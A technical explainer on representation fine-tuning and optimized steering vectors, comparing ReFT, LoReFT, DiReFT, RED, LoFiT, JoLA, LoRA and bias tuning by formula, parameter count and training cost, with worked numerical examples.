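# Representation fine-tuning and optimized steering vectors: how they are trained and what they cost

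## Background: hidden states, steering vectors and fine-tuning

Representation fine-tuning and optimized steering vectors adapt a language model without changing its weights, the numbers it learned in training. Instead, they edit the vectors that the model computes between input and output. Both methods find the edit by gradient descent, which repeatedly runs the model with the edit in place, measures how far the output is from the desired one, and adjusts the edit to reduce the difference. The edit is sometimes a single vector of a few thousand numbers, in a model with billions of weights.

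Engineers and interpretability researchers came to these methods for different reasons. Engineers wanted an alternative that used fewer resources than fine-tuning, the ordinary way of retraining a model for a new task. Interpretability researchers, who study how trained networks work internally, had already been overwriting a network's internal vectors to find out what those vectors encode.

### Hidden states and the residual stream

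A transformer, the design behind most current language models, works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The model looks up a vector for each input token, then runs these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer outputs one vector per token, called the token's *hidden state* at that layer. Its width, $d$, is the same at every layer. The smallest GPT-2 has 12 layers and a width of 768, while GPT-3 has 96 layers and a width of 12,288.

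Each layer has two parts. Attention brings in information from other tokens, and a feed-forward network then works on each token separately. Neither part replaces the hidden state. Each adds its output to it, so that for token $t$ at layer $l$

$$h_t^{(l)} = h_t^{(l-1)} + a_t^{(l)} + m_t^{(l)},$$

where $a$ is the output of attention and $m$ that of the feed-forward network. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the *residual stream*. Two of its properties matter here. Whatever one layer adds remains in the sum for all later layers unless one of them cancels it, so an edit made once, halfway up, can affect everything above it. And the stream has no preferred axes: one could rotate it, rotate every matrix that touches it to match, and get the same model. There is therefore no strong reason to expect a concept to sit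 in a single coordinate of the hidden state.

After the final layer, the model normalizes the last token's hidden state and multiplies it by a matrix with one row per vocabulary entry. The softmax function turns the resulting scores into probabilities for the next token.

### The forward pass, the backward pass and frozen weights

A *forward pass* is one run of the model from input tokens to probabilities. Training also computes a loss, a number that is small when the output is good. The usual loss for language models is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to each correct next token, summed over the text.

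The *backward pass* computes how the loss would change if each trainable number changed slightly. It starts at the loss and works back through the layers with the chain rule, using values that the forward pass stored in memory. At each layer it computes one gradient for the hidden state entering the layer, which it needs to continue to the layer below, and another for the layer's weights, which the optimizer uses to update them.

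*Freezing* weights means excluding them from the update. There is then no need to compute their gradients or keep the optimizer's records about them (Adam, the standard optimizer, keeps two running averages for every number it trains). Much of the arithmetic of training remains, however, because gradients for the hidden states may still be needed. For example, if the only trainable object is a vector added after layer 6 of a 12-layer model, the gradient of the loss has to pass back through six frozen layers to reach it.

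### Steering vectors and the contrastive mean

A *steering vector* is a fixed vector $v$ of width $d$ that one adds to hidden states in order to change the model's behaviour:

$$h' = h + \alpha v.$$

The *steering factor* $\alpha$ sets the strength of the steering. Steering with a vector is the simplest case of an *intervention*, a function that overwrites chosen hidden states at a chosen layer and set of token positions. A run of the model with an intervention active is an *intervened forward pass*.

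The cheapest common way to get a steering vector involves no training at all. Collect texts that have some property and texts that lack it, run the model on both, and subtract one average hidden state from the other. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AXBENCH*, a benchmark of steering methods, write this *contrastive mean*, or DiffMean, as

$$v = \frac{1}{|H^+|}\sum_{h \in H^+} h \;-\; \frac{1}{|H^-|}\sum_{h \in H^-} h,$$

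where $H^+$ holds the hidden states of all tokens in the texts with the property and $H^-$ those of all tokens in the texts without it.

In a toy model of width 2, texts about bridges give the hidden states (2, 6) and (4, 4), with mean (3, 5). Other texts give (1, 0) and (−1, 2), with mean (0, 1). The difference between the means is (3, 4). Dividing it by its length, 5, as Wu and colleagues do, gives the direction (0.6, 0.8). Steering with a factor of 2 adds twice this direction to a new hidden state, so (1, 1) becomes (2.2, 2.6), which is closer to the hidden states of the bridge texts.

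This calculation needs only forward passes and an average. It has no loss function, so it doesn't test whether adding the vector changes the output as intended. If the bridge texts are longer or more formal than the others, the vector will include that difference too. An *optimized steering vector* has the same form and number of parameters, but gradient descent sets its values based on their effect on the model's output.

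### Full fine-tuning, PEFT and LoRA

Full fine-tuning starts from the pretrained weights and adjusts all of them to raise the probability of the desired outputs on a new dataset, usually one far smaller than the pretraining dataset. The result is a second model as large as the first. For GPT-3, that means storing another 175 billion weights for every task. Training also requires storing the optimizer's state.

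*Parameter-efficient fine-tuning* (PEFT) trains a small number of parameters and freezes the rest. Some methods insert small modules, called adapters, between or beside the existing layers. Others put artificial tokens before the input and train their vectors. Adapters add steps to every forward pass. The model must also process artificial tokens each time it runs, and they use up part of the input length.

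LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, avoids this extra work. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, take a frozen weight matrix $W_0$ with $d$ rows and $k$ columns and add to it a product of two thin matrices:

$$W = W_0 + BA,$$

where $B$ is $d \times r$, $A$ is $r \times k$, and the rank $r$ is small. Only $A$ and $B$ are trainable. For a square matrix of width 4,096 and rank 8 that makes 65,536 numbers in place of 16.8 million. $B$ starts at zero, so training begins from exactly the original model. After training one can compute the sum once and store it, and the adapted model then runs as fast as the original. The price is a restriction: the change to each matrix has rank $r$ at most. Hu and colleagues bet that useful changes are of low rank anyway, and in their experiments LoRA matched or beat full fine-tuning on several models.

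### Where trained interventions came from

Subramani, Suresh and Peters (2022), in *Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models*, asked whether adding a single vector could make a frozen model produce a given sentence word for word. They used GPT-2 with width 768. For each target sentence, they started from a random vector, ran the model on the sentence with the vector added, computed the cross-entropy, and backpropagated to update only the vector. Then they had the model generate from a start token and the finished vector.

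This worked almost perfectly in the middle of the network but poorly at the input and output ends. They scored the output with BLEU, which measures overlap in word sequences and gives 100 for an exact match. Adding the vector at every position after the attention part of layer 6 gave 100, and adding it there at the first position alone gave 99.8. Adding it to the input embeddings gave 34, and adding it just before the output matrix gave 7.

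Their test on restaurant reviews comes closer to a general change in behaviour than reproducing a single sentence does. They extracted a vector for each of 100 positive and 100 negative sentences, averaged each group, and subtracted one average from the other, giving a contrastive mean of optimized vectors. Adding this difference at 1.5 times its length turned "the desserts were very bland" into "the desserts were very tasty". At higher strengths the generated text often repeated itself, as tends to happen with steering vectors of every kind.

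Interpretability researchers instead began by asking how to show that a hidden state encodes a particular fact and that the network uses it. Their standard tool is the *interchange intervention*, in which they run the network on a base input and a source input, then copy part of the hidden state from the source run into the base run. If that part encodes the fact, the output should change exactly as a change in the fact would require.

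*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) uses a toy network to show how this test can mislead. The network takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and should output "true" only when both are 1. Its hidden state is the input rotated by 20 degrees, and its output is the sum of the hidden state's two coordinates minus 1.8. A positive output means "true".

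- On the base input (0, 1) the hidden state is (−0.34, 0.94) and the output is −1.2, so "false".
- On the source input (1, 1) the hidden state is (0.60, 1.28) and the output is 0.08, so "true".
- With the first coordinate copied from source to base, the hidden state is (0.60, 0.94) and the output is −0.26, still "false".

If the first coordinate had encoded the first input, the copy would have produced "true". The network does represent its inputs separately, but it spreads that information over both coordinates. When we rotate both hidden states back by 20 degrees, copy the first coordinate, and rotate forward again, the output is 0.08.

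In a real network nobody knows the right rotation in advance. *Distributed alignment search* (DAS), the method that Geiger and colleagues propose, learns it by gradient descent while the network stays frozen. In the notation of later work, with $b$ for the base hidden state and $s$ for the source, the swap is

$$b + R^\top(Rs - Rb),$$

where $R$ has $r$ rows of width $d$, all of length 1 and at right angles to one another. The rows of $R$ pick out an $r$-dimensional subspace. The formula removes what the base run holds in that subspace and puts in what the source run holds there, and leaves the rest of the hidden state untouched.

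Geiger and colleagues tried the method on a network trained to take two pairs of objects and decide whether the objects are equal in both pairs or unequal in both. A brute-force search over groups of neurons found an alignment that predicted the output after 60% of swaps. Learned rotations reached 100% in the best settings. The researchers also ran the method on untrained networks with random weights. It failed on small ones, but once the hidden state was orders of magnitude wider than the input, it began to find subspaces that steered the output. A learned intervention can exploit structure that happens to be present, so its success is weaker evidence of what the network learned than it may seem.

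*Interpretability at Scale* (2023) applied DAS to Alpaca, an instruction-following language model, and also learned the size of the subspace. *ReFT* (2024) dropped the source input. It used gradient descent to learn both where in the hidden state to write and what to write there, with the correct answer to a task as the target, and named this representation fine-tuning. Its main variant, LoReFT, keeps the form of the DAS formula but replaces the source values with learned ones.

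### The AxBench task and its score

Many comparisons of these methods use AxBench, Wu and colleagues' benchmark. The task is to make a model include a given concept in its response while still following the instruction. *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) gives "terms related to apple trees" as an example of a concept. A good response to a request for travel advice would be usable advice that also mentions apple trees.

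The benchmark uses two instruction-tuned models from Google, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, at two layers each, with 500 concepts per layer. Each concept has 144 training examples. Half are responses containing the concept, written by OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, and half are ordinary responses from the Gemma model itself. The two halves therefore differ in authorship as well as in the concept, and a contrastive mean may pick up some of both differences.

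For the test, the steered model responds to 10 instructions that were not part of the training data, at each of 14 steering factors. A language model acting as judge gives every response a 0, 1 or 2 for each of three qualities: how well it incorporates the concept ($c$), how well it relates to the instruction ($i$), and how fluent it is ($f$). The score is their harmonic mean,

$$S = \frac{3}{1/c + 1/i + 1/f},$$

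which counts as zero if any rating is zero. Ratings of 2, 2 and 2 give 2. Ratings of 2, 1 and 2 give 1.5, a little below the ordinary average of 1.67. Ratings of 2, 2 and 0 give nothing, where an ordinary average would have given 1.33. A steering vector so strong that the model repeats "apple" without end scores zero, and so does one so weak that no apple appears. Five of the instructions serve to pick the best steering factor for each concept, and the other five supply the reported score.

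Scores near 2 were rare in the original experiments. Prompting the model to include the concept scored 0.89 on average. The concepts come from automatically generated labels, which Wu and colleagues acknowledge tend to focus on particular words and miss more abstract ideas. A high AxBench score is good evidence that a method can make a model talk about something, but weaker evidence that it can make a model more honest or careful.

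### Fewer parameters and cheaper training

*ReFT* reports that LoReFT trained Llama-2 7B to follow instructions with 0.0039% as many parameters as the model has, or about one for every 26,000 weights. LoRA used 0.1245% in the same comparison. The paper calls LoReFT 15 to 65 times "more efficient" than LoRA, but that range compares only parameter counts, not time or memory.

Training far fewer parameters can reduce memory use and training time by much smaller factors. When Hu and colleagues applied LoRA to GPT-3, they cut the number of trainable parameters by a factor of about 10,000, but memory use during training fell by a factor of only 3.4, from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes. Speed rose from 32.5 to 43.1 tokens per second on each processor, which shortens training by a quarter. GPT-3's stored weights are also 350 gigabytes, so on these figures, training even fewer parameters would have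 saved almost no more memory.

An intervention can have thousands of times fewer parameters than the model it edits, and tens of times fewer than LoRA. How much compute does that save in training, and how much accuracy does the model lose?

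## The forms a trained intervention can take

*ReFT* defines an intervention as a triple $\langle \Phi, P, l \rangle$. $\Phi$ is a function with learned parameters that takes a vector of width $d$ and returns another vector of width $d$. $P$ is a set of token positions and $l$ is a layer. As soon as layer $l$ has computed its hidden states, the program overwrites those at the chosen positions:

$$h_p^{(l)} \leftarrow \begin{cases} \Phi\big(h_p^{(l)}\big) & \text{if } p \in P, \\ h_p^{(l)} & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

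One can train several interventions together, each with its own parameters, as long as no two edit the same position in the same layer. Otherwise, the result could depend on which edit ran first.

The same triple applies beyond language models. *Beyond Parameter Finetuning* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses it for networks that process graphs, with nodes in place of token positions. Methods differ mostly in $\Phi$.

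### Adding, removing and setting a component

The simplest $\Phi$ adds a steering vector, giving $h + \alpha v$. It shifts every hidden state by the same amount, however strongly the state already expressed the property. For example, in a model of width 3, suppose the hidden state is $h = (2, 1, 3)$ and the steering direction is the unit vector $v = (0.6, 0.8, 0)$. The component of $h$ along $v$ is $v \cdot h = 2$. Steering with $\alpha = 2$ gives $(3.2, 2.6, 3)$, whose component along $v$ is 4. A hidden state that started with a component of 10 would end with 12.

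Removing the component along $v$ is an edit that does depend on the hidden state. For $v$ of length 1,

$$\Phi(h) = h - (v \cdot h)\,v.$$

In the example, this gives (0.8, −0.6, 3), whose component along $v$ is 0. A hidden state with a component of 10 would also end at 0. This edit can suppress a property but can't introduce one. Some steering methods multiply the subtracted term by a constant. A constant of 2 reverses the sign of the component instead of removing it.

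One more trainable number, $b$, makes it possible to set the component to any value:

$$\Phi(h) = h + (b - v \cdot h)\,v.$$

With $b = 7$ the example becomes (5, 5, 3), and every other edited hidden state also ends with a component of 7.

*ReFT* tested how much information this last edit can carry. It used gradient descent to train one direction and one value for $b$, 4,097 numbers in all, to make LLaMA-7B output the opening of *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*. The edit was applied at a single layer, and only to the last token of a short prompt. For most choices of layer, the model reproduced up to 2,048 tokens without an error. However, the book was almost certainly in the model's pretraining data, and when the target was random tokens, the model reproduced no more than 128. Much of the 2,048-token result therefore comes from the edit triggering text already stored in the weights.

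### DiReFT and LoReFT

The two standard ReFT interventions edit $r$ directions at once, and the size of the edit can depend on the whole hidden state. DiReFT is

$$\Phi(h) = h + W_2^\top (W_1 h + b),$$

where $W_1$ and $W_2$ have $r$ rows of width $d$, and $b$ holds $r$ numbers. The inner part computes $r$ numbers from the hidden state. Multiplying by $W_2^\top$ turns them into a vector of width $d$, a weighted sum of the rows of $W_2$, which the edit adds to $h$. If $W_1$ is zero, that vector is the same for every input and DiReFT reduces to a steering vector. The formula looks like LoRA's, but LoRA needs a weight matrix to modify and the residual stream has none. *ReFT* describes DiReFT as LoRA applied directly to hidden states.

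LoReFT comes from the swap that distributed alignment search uses. With $h$ for the base hidden state and $s$ for the source, that swap is

$$h + R^\top (Rs - Rh),$$

where the $r$ rows of $R$ are orthonormal, that is, of length 1 and at right angles to one another. Someone who wants the model to do better on a task usually has no source input to hand. But $s$ enters the formula only through $Rs$, which is just $r$ numbers. LoReFT replaces these with a learned linear function of the hidden state itself, $Wh + b$:

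$$\Phi(h) = h + R^\top (Wh + b - Rh).$$

$R$ fixes which components to overwrite, while $W$ and $b$ determine their new values. Gradient descent learns all three together.

For a rank-1 example, let $h = (2, 1, 3)$ again, with $R = (0.6, 0.8, 0)$, $W = (0, 0, 1)$ and $b = 4$.

- The present component is $Rh = 2$.
- The new value is $Wh + b = 3 + 4 = 7$.
- The difference is 5, so the edit adds $5 \times (0.6, 0.8, 0) = (3, 4, 0)$.
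- The result is (5, 5, 3).

The component along $R$ has gone from 2 to 7. Two of the three coordinates changed, but the vector moved only along $R$. Its component along (−0.8, 0.6, 0), which is perpendicular to $R$, is still −1, and its third coordinate is still 3. But the size of the edit depended on that third coordinate. If it had been −1, the new component along $R$ would have been 3 and the result would have been (2.6, 1.8, −1).

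DiReFT with the same numbers ($W_2 = R$, $W_1 = W$) adds 7 to the component instead of setting it to 7, and gives (6.2, 6.6, 3).

At equal rank, LoReFT and DiReFT can represent exactly the same functions. DiReFT reproduces a LoReFT edit when $W_2 = R$ and $W_1 = W - R$, with the same bias. In the other direction, any $W_2^\top$ factors as $R^\top T$, where $R$ has orthonormal rows and $T$ is an $r \times r$ matrix. LoReFT with $W = TW_1 + R$ and bias $Tb$ then gives the same output as the DiReFT edit. If one of them scores higher at the same rank, layers and positions, the difference must come from training.

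### What the orthonormal rows are for

The edit sets the component to exactly 7 because the rows of $R$ are orthonormal. Suppose the row in the example were twice as long, $R = (1.2, 1.6, 0)$. Then $Rh = 4$, the difference from 7 is 3, and the edit adds (3.6, 4.8, 0). Measured with the same row, the new component is 16. The formula still defines a usable edit, but $Wh + b$ is no longer the component's value after the edit.

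Orthogonal directions divide the edited subspace into parts that don't overlap. *ReFT* used this to combine two skills in a rank-8 LoReFT, training four directions to complete English text in German and the other four to follow English instructions, with 1,000 examples for each. With only the German half active, the model answered a question about reducing air pollution with a fragment of a German sentence. With only the instruction half active, it gave a list of measures in English. With both active, it gave a list in German. The evidence is a few sample outputs, without a score or a control with non-orthogonal directions, so it's unclear how much the orthogonality constraint contributed.

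Requiring $R$ to have orthonormal rows makes training slower. An ordinary gradient step changes every entry of $R$ freely, so the rows stop being orthonormal. The usual remedy is to train an unconstrained matrix and compute $R$ from it on every pass. The neural network library PyTorch offers three formulas for this, including the matrix exponential, but its documentation notes that two of them are slow for very thin or very wide matrices, such as one with 8 rows and 4,096 columns. The backward pass also has to go through this calculation. DiReFT skips both the calculation and the multiplication $Rh$, which shortens training according to *ReFT*; dropping the constraint also lowers memory use. These savings apply only to the edit, and the passes through the frozen model require as much computation as before.

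*ReFT* compares several versions of the formula on four sets of arithmetic problems. The scores are average accuracy in percent.

| Function | LLaMA-7B | LLaMA-13B |
|---|---|---|
| $h + R^\top b$ | 31.3 | 39.5 |
| $h + R^\top(b - Rh)$ | 37.1 | 47.4 |
| $h + R^\top(Wh + b)$ | 42.9 | 49.3 |
| $h + W_2^\top(W_1h + b - W_2h)$ | 42.4 | 49.0 |
| DiReFT | 40.6 | 48.0 |
| LoReFT | 42.6 | 49.6 |

The versions in the last four rows can all represent the same functions at a given rank, and three of them score within 0.6 points of each other on both models. DiReFT scores a little lower, but probably not because it lacks the constraint, since the version in the row above lacks it too. DiReFT was the only version with its own training settings, while the others used those chosen for LoReFT.

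Letting the edit depend on the hidden state made a much larger difference. The version in the top row adds a fixed vector, $R^\top b$, so it is a steering vector in every edited layer, and it scores about 10 points below LoReFT. At rank 8 and width 4,096, it also wastefully trains 32,776 parameters per layer to specify a vector of 4,096 numbers. Settings tuned for LoReFT may not have suited this version, so tuning it separately could narrow the gap.

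### Counting parameters

$R$ and $W$ have $rd$ entries each and $b$ has $r$, so a LoReFT edit has

$$2rd + r$$

trainable numbers. DiReFT has the same count. When all edited positions in a layer share one function, the count doesn't depend on how many positions there are.

LLaMA-7B has 32 layers of width 4,096. A rank-8 edit has $2 \times 8 \times 4{,}096 + 8 = 65{,}544$ parameters, so one edit in each layer makes 2,097,408. That is 0.031% of the model's 6.7 billion weights, the figure *ReFT* reports for its reasoning experiments. The DiReFT runs in those experiments had the same total, with rank 16 in eight layers and separate functions for the start and the end of the prompt.

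Rank-8 LoRA on a single square matrix of width 4,096 trains almost as many parameters as LoReFT does on a whole layer. LoReFT trains fewer parameters overall mainly because a layer has one hidden state per token but several weight matrices, and LoRA usually adapts more than one of these matrices, often at a higher rank. In the same experiments, LoRA trained 0.826% of the model.

Edits can be much smaller. *HEFT* (Hill, 2025) trained a single rank-4 LoReFT edit at layer 15 of Llama-2 7B, which by the formula has 32,772 parameters. *ReFT* used an edit of the same size at the same layer, applied only to the last prompt token, to make a chat model imitate an over-cautious chatbot from five examples. A steering vector for Llama-2 7B has 4,096 parameters.

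### Choosing positions and layers

*ReFT* edits only the first $p$ and last $s$ tokens of the prompt. The number of edited tokens is therefore fixed, and editing a prompt of a thousand tokens takes no more computation than editing one of fifty. But if a prompt has fewer than $p + s$ tokens, the edits at each end cover at most half of it. The hyperparameter search covered values from 1 to 11 for both $p$ and $s$.

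The edit applies only within the prompt, but it affects the whole response. Each generated token attends to the prompt tokens, and above layer $l$ the model computes their keys and values from the edited hidden states. The influence may weaken as the response gets longer, which *ReFT* suggests as one reason its methods did worse on problems that need long chains of reasoning.

An intervention can also edit the whole prompt, but the computation this takes grows with the prompt's length. Steering vectors have traditionally edited every token, including those the model generates. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2026) calls these full-sequence steering vectors and instead trains vectors for a few prompt tokens. The definition of $P$ includes only positions in the input, so for a full-sequence vector $P$ has to grow as the model generates tokens. The choice of positions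 can also depend on the input. For example, Zhang and colleagues mostly edit the nodes of a graph about which the network's prediction is least certain.

Steering vectors normally go into a single layer. The best LoReFT setting for the reasoning tasks used all layers, while the best one for following instructions used only layers 3, 9, 18 and 24. *ReFT* recommends starting with every layer and then removing some. It also recommends starting with a rank below 32, because a higher rank doesn't reliably help. It reports that editing one position always did worse than editing several, but editing too many can slow down training. These are rules of thumb from one group's experiments, mostly on LLaMA models.

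### Edits inside a layer: RED, LoFiT and JoLA

Other methods train similar functions but apply them to what attention or the feed-forward network outputs, before it joins the residual stream.

RED, short for representation editing, multiplies each coordinate of the feed-forward output $m$ by a learned number and adds another. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Advancing Parameter Efficiency in Fine-tuning via Representation Editing*, write it as

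$$m' = s \odot m + b,$$

where $\odot$ multiplies coordinate by coordinate. Training starts with every entry of $s$ at 1 and every entry of $b$ at 0, so that the model is unchanged at first. RED edits every token in every layer. With two vectors of width 4,096 in each of 32 layers it has 262,144 parameters on Llama-2 7B.

Because the residual stream is a sum, adding $b$ to the feed-forward output has the same effect as adding it to the hidden state after the layer, so this half of RED is a steering vector in every layer. The scaling half has no such equivalent because it changes only the feed-forward network's contribution to the stream. It also works along the fixed coordinate axes, whereas LoReFT learns its directions, but it can change all 4,096 coordinates by different proportions, which a rank-8 edit cannot.

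LoFiT edits attention heads. Attention in each layer consists of several heads that work in parallel, and each produces a short vector $z$ for every token. The layer joins these vectors and multiplies them by a matrix to get the attention output. Llama-2 7B has 32 heads in each of its 32 layers, with outputs of width 128. Yin, Ye and Durrett (2024), in *LoFiT*, train in two steps:

1. They scale the output of every head, $z' = (1 + A) \odot z$, and learn $A$ by gradient descent, with a penalty that pushes its entries towards zero. Then they select the heads whose $A$ has the largest norm, about 3% of the total in their main experiments.
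2. They discard the scaling and train a vector $v$ for each selected head, which they add to its output at every token: $z' = z + v$.

For Llama-2 7B this leaves 32 heads and $32 \times 128 = 4{,}096$ parameters, as many as in a single steering vector. However, finding those heads first required training 131,072 parameters, and the method needs two separate training runs, so the final parameter count understates the training required.

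Selecting the heads seems to help. Averaged over three models and three tasks, accuracy was 73.4% with the selected heads, 69.4% with the same number of random heads, and 67.2% with all the heads in one layer.

LoFiT adds a fixed vector to each selected head's output, which shifts the attention output by a fixed vector. It therefore amounts to adding steering vectors in several layers, each limited to the directions that the selected heads can write to. It falls just outside the ReFT definition because the shift happens midway through the layer, so the layer's feed-forward network receives the shifted values.

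Lai, Fraser and Titov (2025), in *Joint Localization and Activation Editing for Low-Resource Fine-Tuning*, object that heads chosen for their response to scaling need not be the best ones for an added vector. Their method, JoLA, trains the choice of heads together with the edit:

$$z' = (1 + g_m\, m) \odot z + g_a\, a.$$

In this formula $m$ is a learned scaling vector, $a$ is a learned offset, and the gates $g_m$ and $g_a$ are numbers between 0 and 1, one pair per head. When both gates are 0, the head is unedited. Each training step draws the gates at random from distributions that can yield exactly 0 or 1, and training adjusts these distributions. A penalty on the expected number of open gates closes those that do little to reduce the loss. After training, each remaining gate is set to its average value. Every head starts with trainable vectors, so a model of this shape begins with 262,144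 numbers plus the gates, and most of them are removed.

Lai and colleagues also compared where to edit, using 200 training examples per task. Editing attention heads worked better than editing bias terms, feed-forward outputs or hidden states, and offsets contributed more than scaling. Their hidden-state result is somewhat uncertain evidence about LoReFT because they describe ReFT as acting within the feed-forward layers, while *ReFT* places the edit on the output of the whole layer.

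| Method | What it edits | Function | Positions | Trained numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering vector | hidden state, one layer | $h + \alpha v$ | usually every token | 4,096 |
| LoReFT, rank 8 | hidden state, all layers | $h + R^\top(Wh + b - Rh)$ | start and end of prompt | 2,097,408 |
| RED | feed-forward output, all layers | $s \odot m + b$ | every token | 262,144 |
| LoFiT | 32 selected heads | $z + v$ | every token | 4,096 in the final edit |
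| JoLA | heads with open gates | gated scaling and offset | every token | 262,144 plus gates at the start |

The counts are for a model with 32 layers, a width of 4,096 and 32 heads per layer.

### Soft prompts and adapters

Researchers call the artificial tokens that some PEFT methods put before the input a *soft prompt*. Is that an intervention?

It makes sense to count soft prompts as a separate method, although a soft prompt can be written as an intervention. A soft prompt of five vectors is equivalent to putting five arbitrary tokens before the input and overwriting their embeddings with the trained vectors. The function at each position is a constant, $\Phi(h) = v$, which is LoReFT at full rank with $R$ as the identity matrix, $W = 0$ and $b = v$. However, the definition of an intervention numbers layers from 1, and embeddings come before layer 1. More importantly, an intervention edits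 hidden states that the model would have computed anyway, while a soft prompt makes the input longer, and every later token can attend to the extra ones. Prefix-tuning also trains vectors for the extra positions at higher layers, so only the second difference applies to it. On its page about ReFT, Stanford NLP also contrasts its interventions with the training of "prefix hidden representations".

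Adapters are harder to exclude. The original adapter is a small network placed after attention or after the feed-forward network:

$$\Phi(h) = h + W_2^\top f(W_1 h),$$

where $f$ is a nonlinear function. Without $f$, and with a bias inside the brackets, this is DiReFT. The definition doesn't require $\Phi$ to be linear or low-rank, so an adapter that acts on the output of a whole layer satisfies it. One that sits between attention and the feed-forward network misses only on location, as LoFiT does. A parallel adapter does fail the test. It takes the input of a component and adds its result to that component's output, so the new value isn't a function of the vector it overwrites.

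*ReFT* would separate the two families by position, arguing that RED is better classed as an adapter because it edits every token. By that standard, steering methods that add a fixed vector at every position would also be adapters, yet *ReFT* lists one of them, activation addition, among the methods its framework covers. Position still matters in practice, because a vector added at every token is a bias term that can be stored with the model's weights, whereas an edit to a few prompt tokens has to remain a separate step.

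## How an intervention differs from a change of weights

If a vector added at every token is a bias term, then training that vector means training a weight. Several researchers have extended this into an argument that steering as a whole is a kind of fine-tuning. It has three premises:

1. A constant vector added at every token equals a bias term.
2. A low-rank edit such as DiReFT has the form of LoRA.
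3. When the changes are small, editing hidden states and editing weights shift the output in nearly the same way.

### Steering vectors as bias terms

A bias is a learned vector that a component adds to its result whatever the input. Suppose the feed-forward network multiplies an inner vector $m$ by a matrix $W_d$ and adds a bias $b$. Steering its output gives

$$W_d m + b + \alpha v = W_d m + (b + \alpha v).$$

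The right-hand side is an unedited network with a different bias. Adding $v$ after the layer therefore has the same effect as changing the bias, and so does adding RED's offset. The equality is exact at any strength $\alpha$, as long as $\alpha$ stays fixed and $v$ is added at every token.

Training only a model's biases is an older idea. *BitFit* (Ben-Zaken, Ravfogel and Goldberg, 2021) trained the biases of BERT, a Google model for analysing text, plus a small classifier on top. Biases make up 0.08% of the parameters in the larger version of BERT. On the validation data of GLUE, a collection of English language-understanding tasks, this method scored 84.2 on average, against 84.1 for full fine-tuning. On the test data it scored 80.9, against the 81.5 and 81.8 that earlier papers had reported for full fine-tuning.

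In the smaller BERT, training the biases also gave a higher average score (82.4) than training the same number of randomly chosen weights (78.5). But on a question-answering dataset, bias training did better than full fine-tuning when the training subset was small and worse when it was large.

These results support steering vectors less than they may seem to, because a steering vector is equivalent only to a bias added directly to the residual stream. The biases that changed most in BERT were those of the attention queries, which help determine which tokens attention draws on, and those inside the feed-forward network. Both come before a nonlinear step, so changing them affects each token differently. Training only these two kinds gave a score of 81.1, which was most of the benefit, and no fixed vector added to the hidden state could do the same.

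### DiReFT as a change of weights

DiReFT resembles LoRA, and in one location it actually is a low-rank change of weights. Apply it at every token to the feed-forward output $y = W_d m$, leaving out the bias for simplicity:

$$y + W_2^\top(W_1 y + b) = (W_d + W_2^\top W_1 W_d)\,m + W_2^\top b.$$

The edit has the same effect as adding $W_2^\top W_1 W_d$, which has rank at most $r$, to $W_d$ and then adding a bias. Adila and Cooper make the same calculation for LoReFT in their blog post *Activation Steering vs. Finetuning*, where the matrix added to $W_d$ is $R^\top(W - R)W_d$.

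LoRA on $W_d$ is still more flexible. It adds $BA$, where $A$ can be any matrix with $r$ rows, whereas for an edit to $y$, $A$ has to equal $W_1 W_d$. The inner vector $m$ is usually much wider than the hidden state, so multiplying by $W_d$ discards part of $m$ that LoRA's change can depend on but an edit to $y$ can't.

The calculation also doesn't cover the usual ReFT interventions, which edit the output of the whole layer. That output includes the incoming stream, which bypasses the feed-forward network through a *skip connection* and so passes through no weight matrix that could be changed to make the same edit. *ReFT* describes LoRA on the attention output matrix as a similar intervention, but notes that earlier work found LoRA on attention alone suboptimal.

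### Small changes to a gated feed-forward network

The third premise comes from calculus. Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*, analyse the gated feed-forward network that Llama, Gemma and Qwen models use:

$$y = W_d m, \qquad m = \phi(a_g) \odot a_u, \qquad a_g = W_g h, \qquad a_u = W_u h.$$

Two matrices turn the input $h$ into two wider vectors. The network applies a nonlinear function $\phi$ to one of them, multiplies the two coordinate by coordinate, and returns the result to width $d$ with $W_d$. Changing $h$ slightly, by $\Delta h$, shifts the output by about

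$$W_d\big[(\phi'(a_g) \odot a_u) \odot (W_g\,\Delta h) + \phi(a_g) \odot (W_u\,\Delta h)\big].$$

Changing the three weight matrices slightly shifts it by about

$$(\Delta W_d)\,m + W_d\big[(\phi'(a_g) \odot a_u) \odot ((\Delta W_g)h) + \phi(a_g) \odot ((\Delta W_u)h)\big].$$

The terms in the brackets match one for one. If some $\Delta h$ satisfies both $W_g\,\Delta h = (\Delta W_g)h$ and $W_u\,\Delta h = (\Delta W_u)h$, the edit reproduces the effect of changing $W_g$ and $W_u$. But the first expression has no term corresponding to $(\Delta W_d)m$.

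For example, take a network of width 2 whose inner vector is a single number, $m = 3$, and let $W_d$ be the column (1, 0). The output is (3, 0). An edit to $h$ can change the 3, but the second coordinate of the output will always be 0. Changing $W_d$ to (1, 0.1) moves the output to (3, 0.3), which no edit to $h$ could produce.

In real models $W_d$ can usually reach most or all directions, so the obstacle is less absolute. The edit shifts the output by $A(h)\,\Delta h$, where $A(h)$ is a $d \times d$ matrix that depends on the token. The edit can imitate a change in $W_d$ only if $(\Delta W_d)m$ lies in the range of $A(h)$. This may well be possible for one token if $\Delta h$ can be chosen freely. But Adila and Cooper point out that the condition must hold for every token, and a trained edit has to compute all the required values of $\Delta h$ with one simple function. They describe a full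 match as very hard, if not impossible, though "very hard" fits the algebra better.

An edit placed after the network avoids the problem because it adds directly to $y$. With a separate vector for every token, such an edit could reproduce the effect of any change to the network's weights.

### Why edit after the skip connection

Adila and colleagues apply their edit one step later, to the layer's whole output $x + y$, where $x$ is the stream entering the feed-forward network and $y$ is the network's output. They found that $y$ was only 40 to 70% as large as $x + y$ in a Llama 3.2 model, and argue that an edit to $y$ misses the rest.

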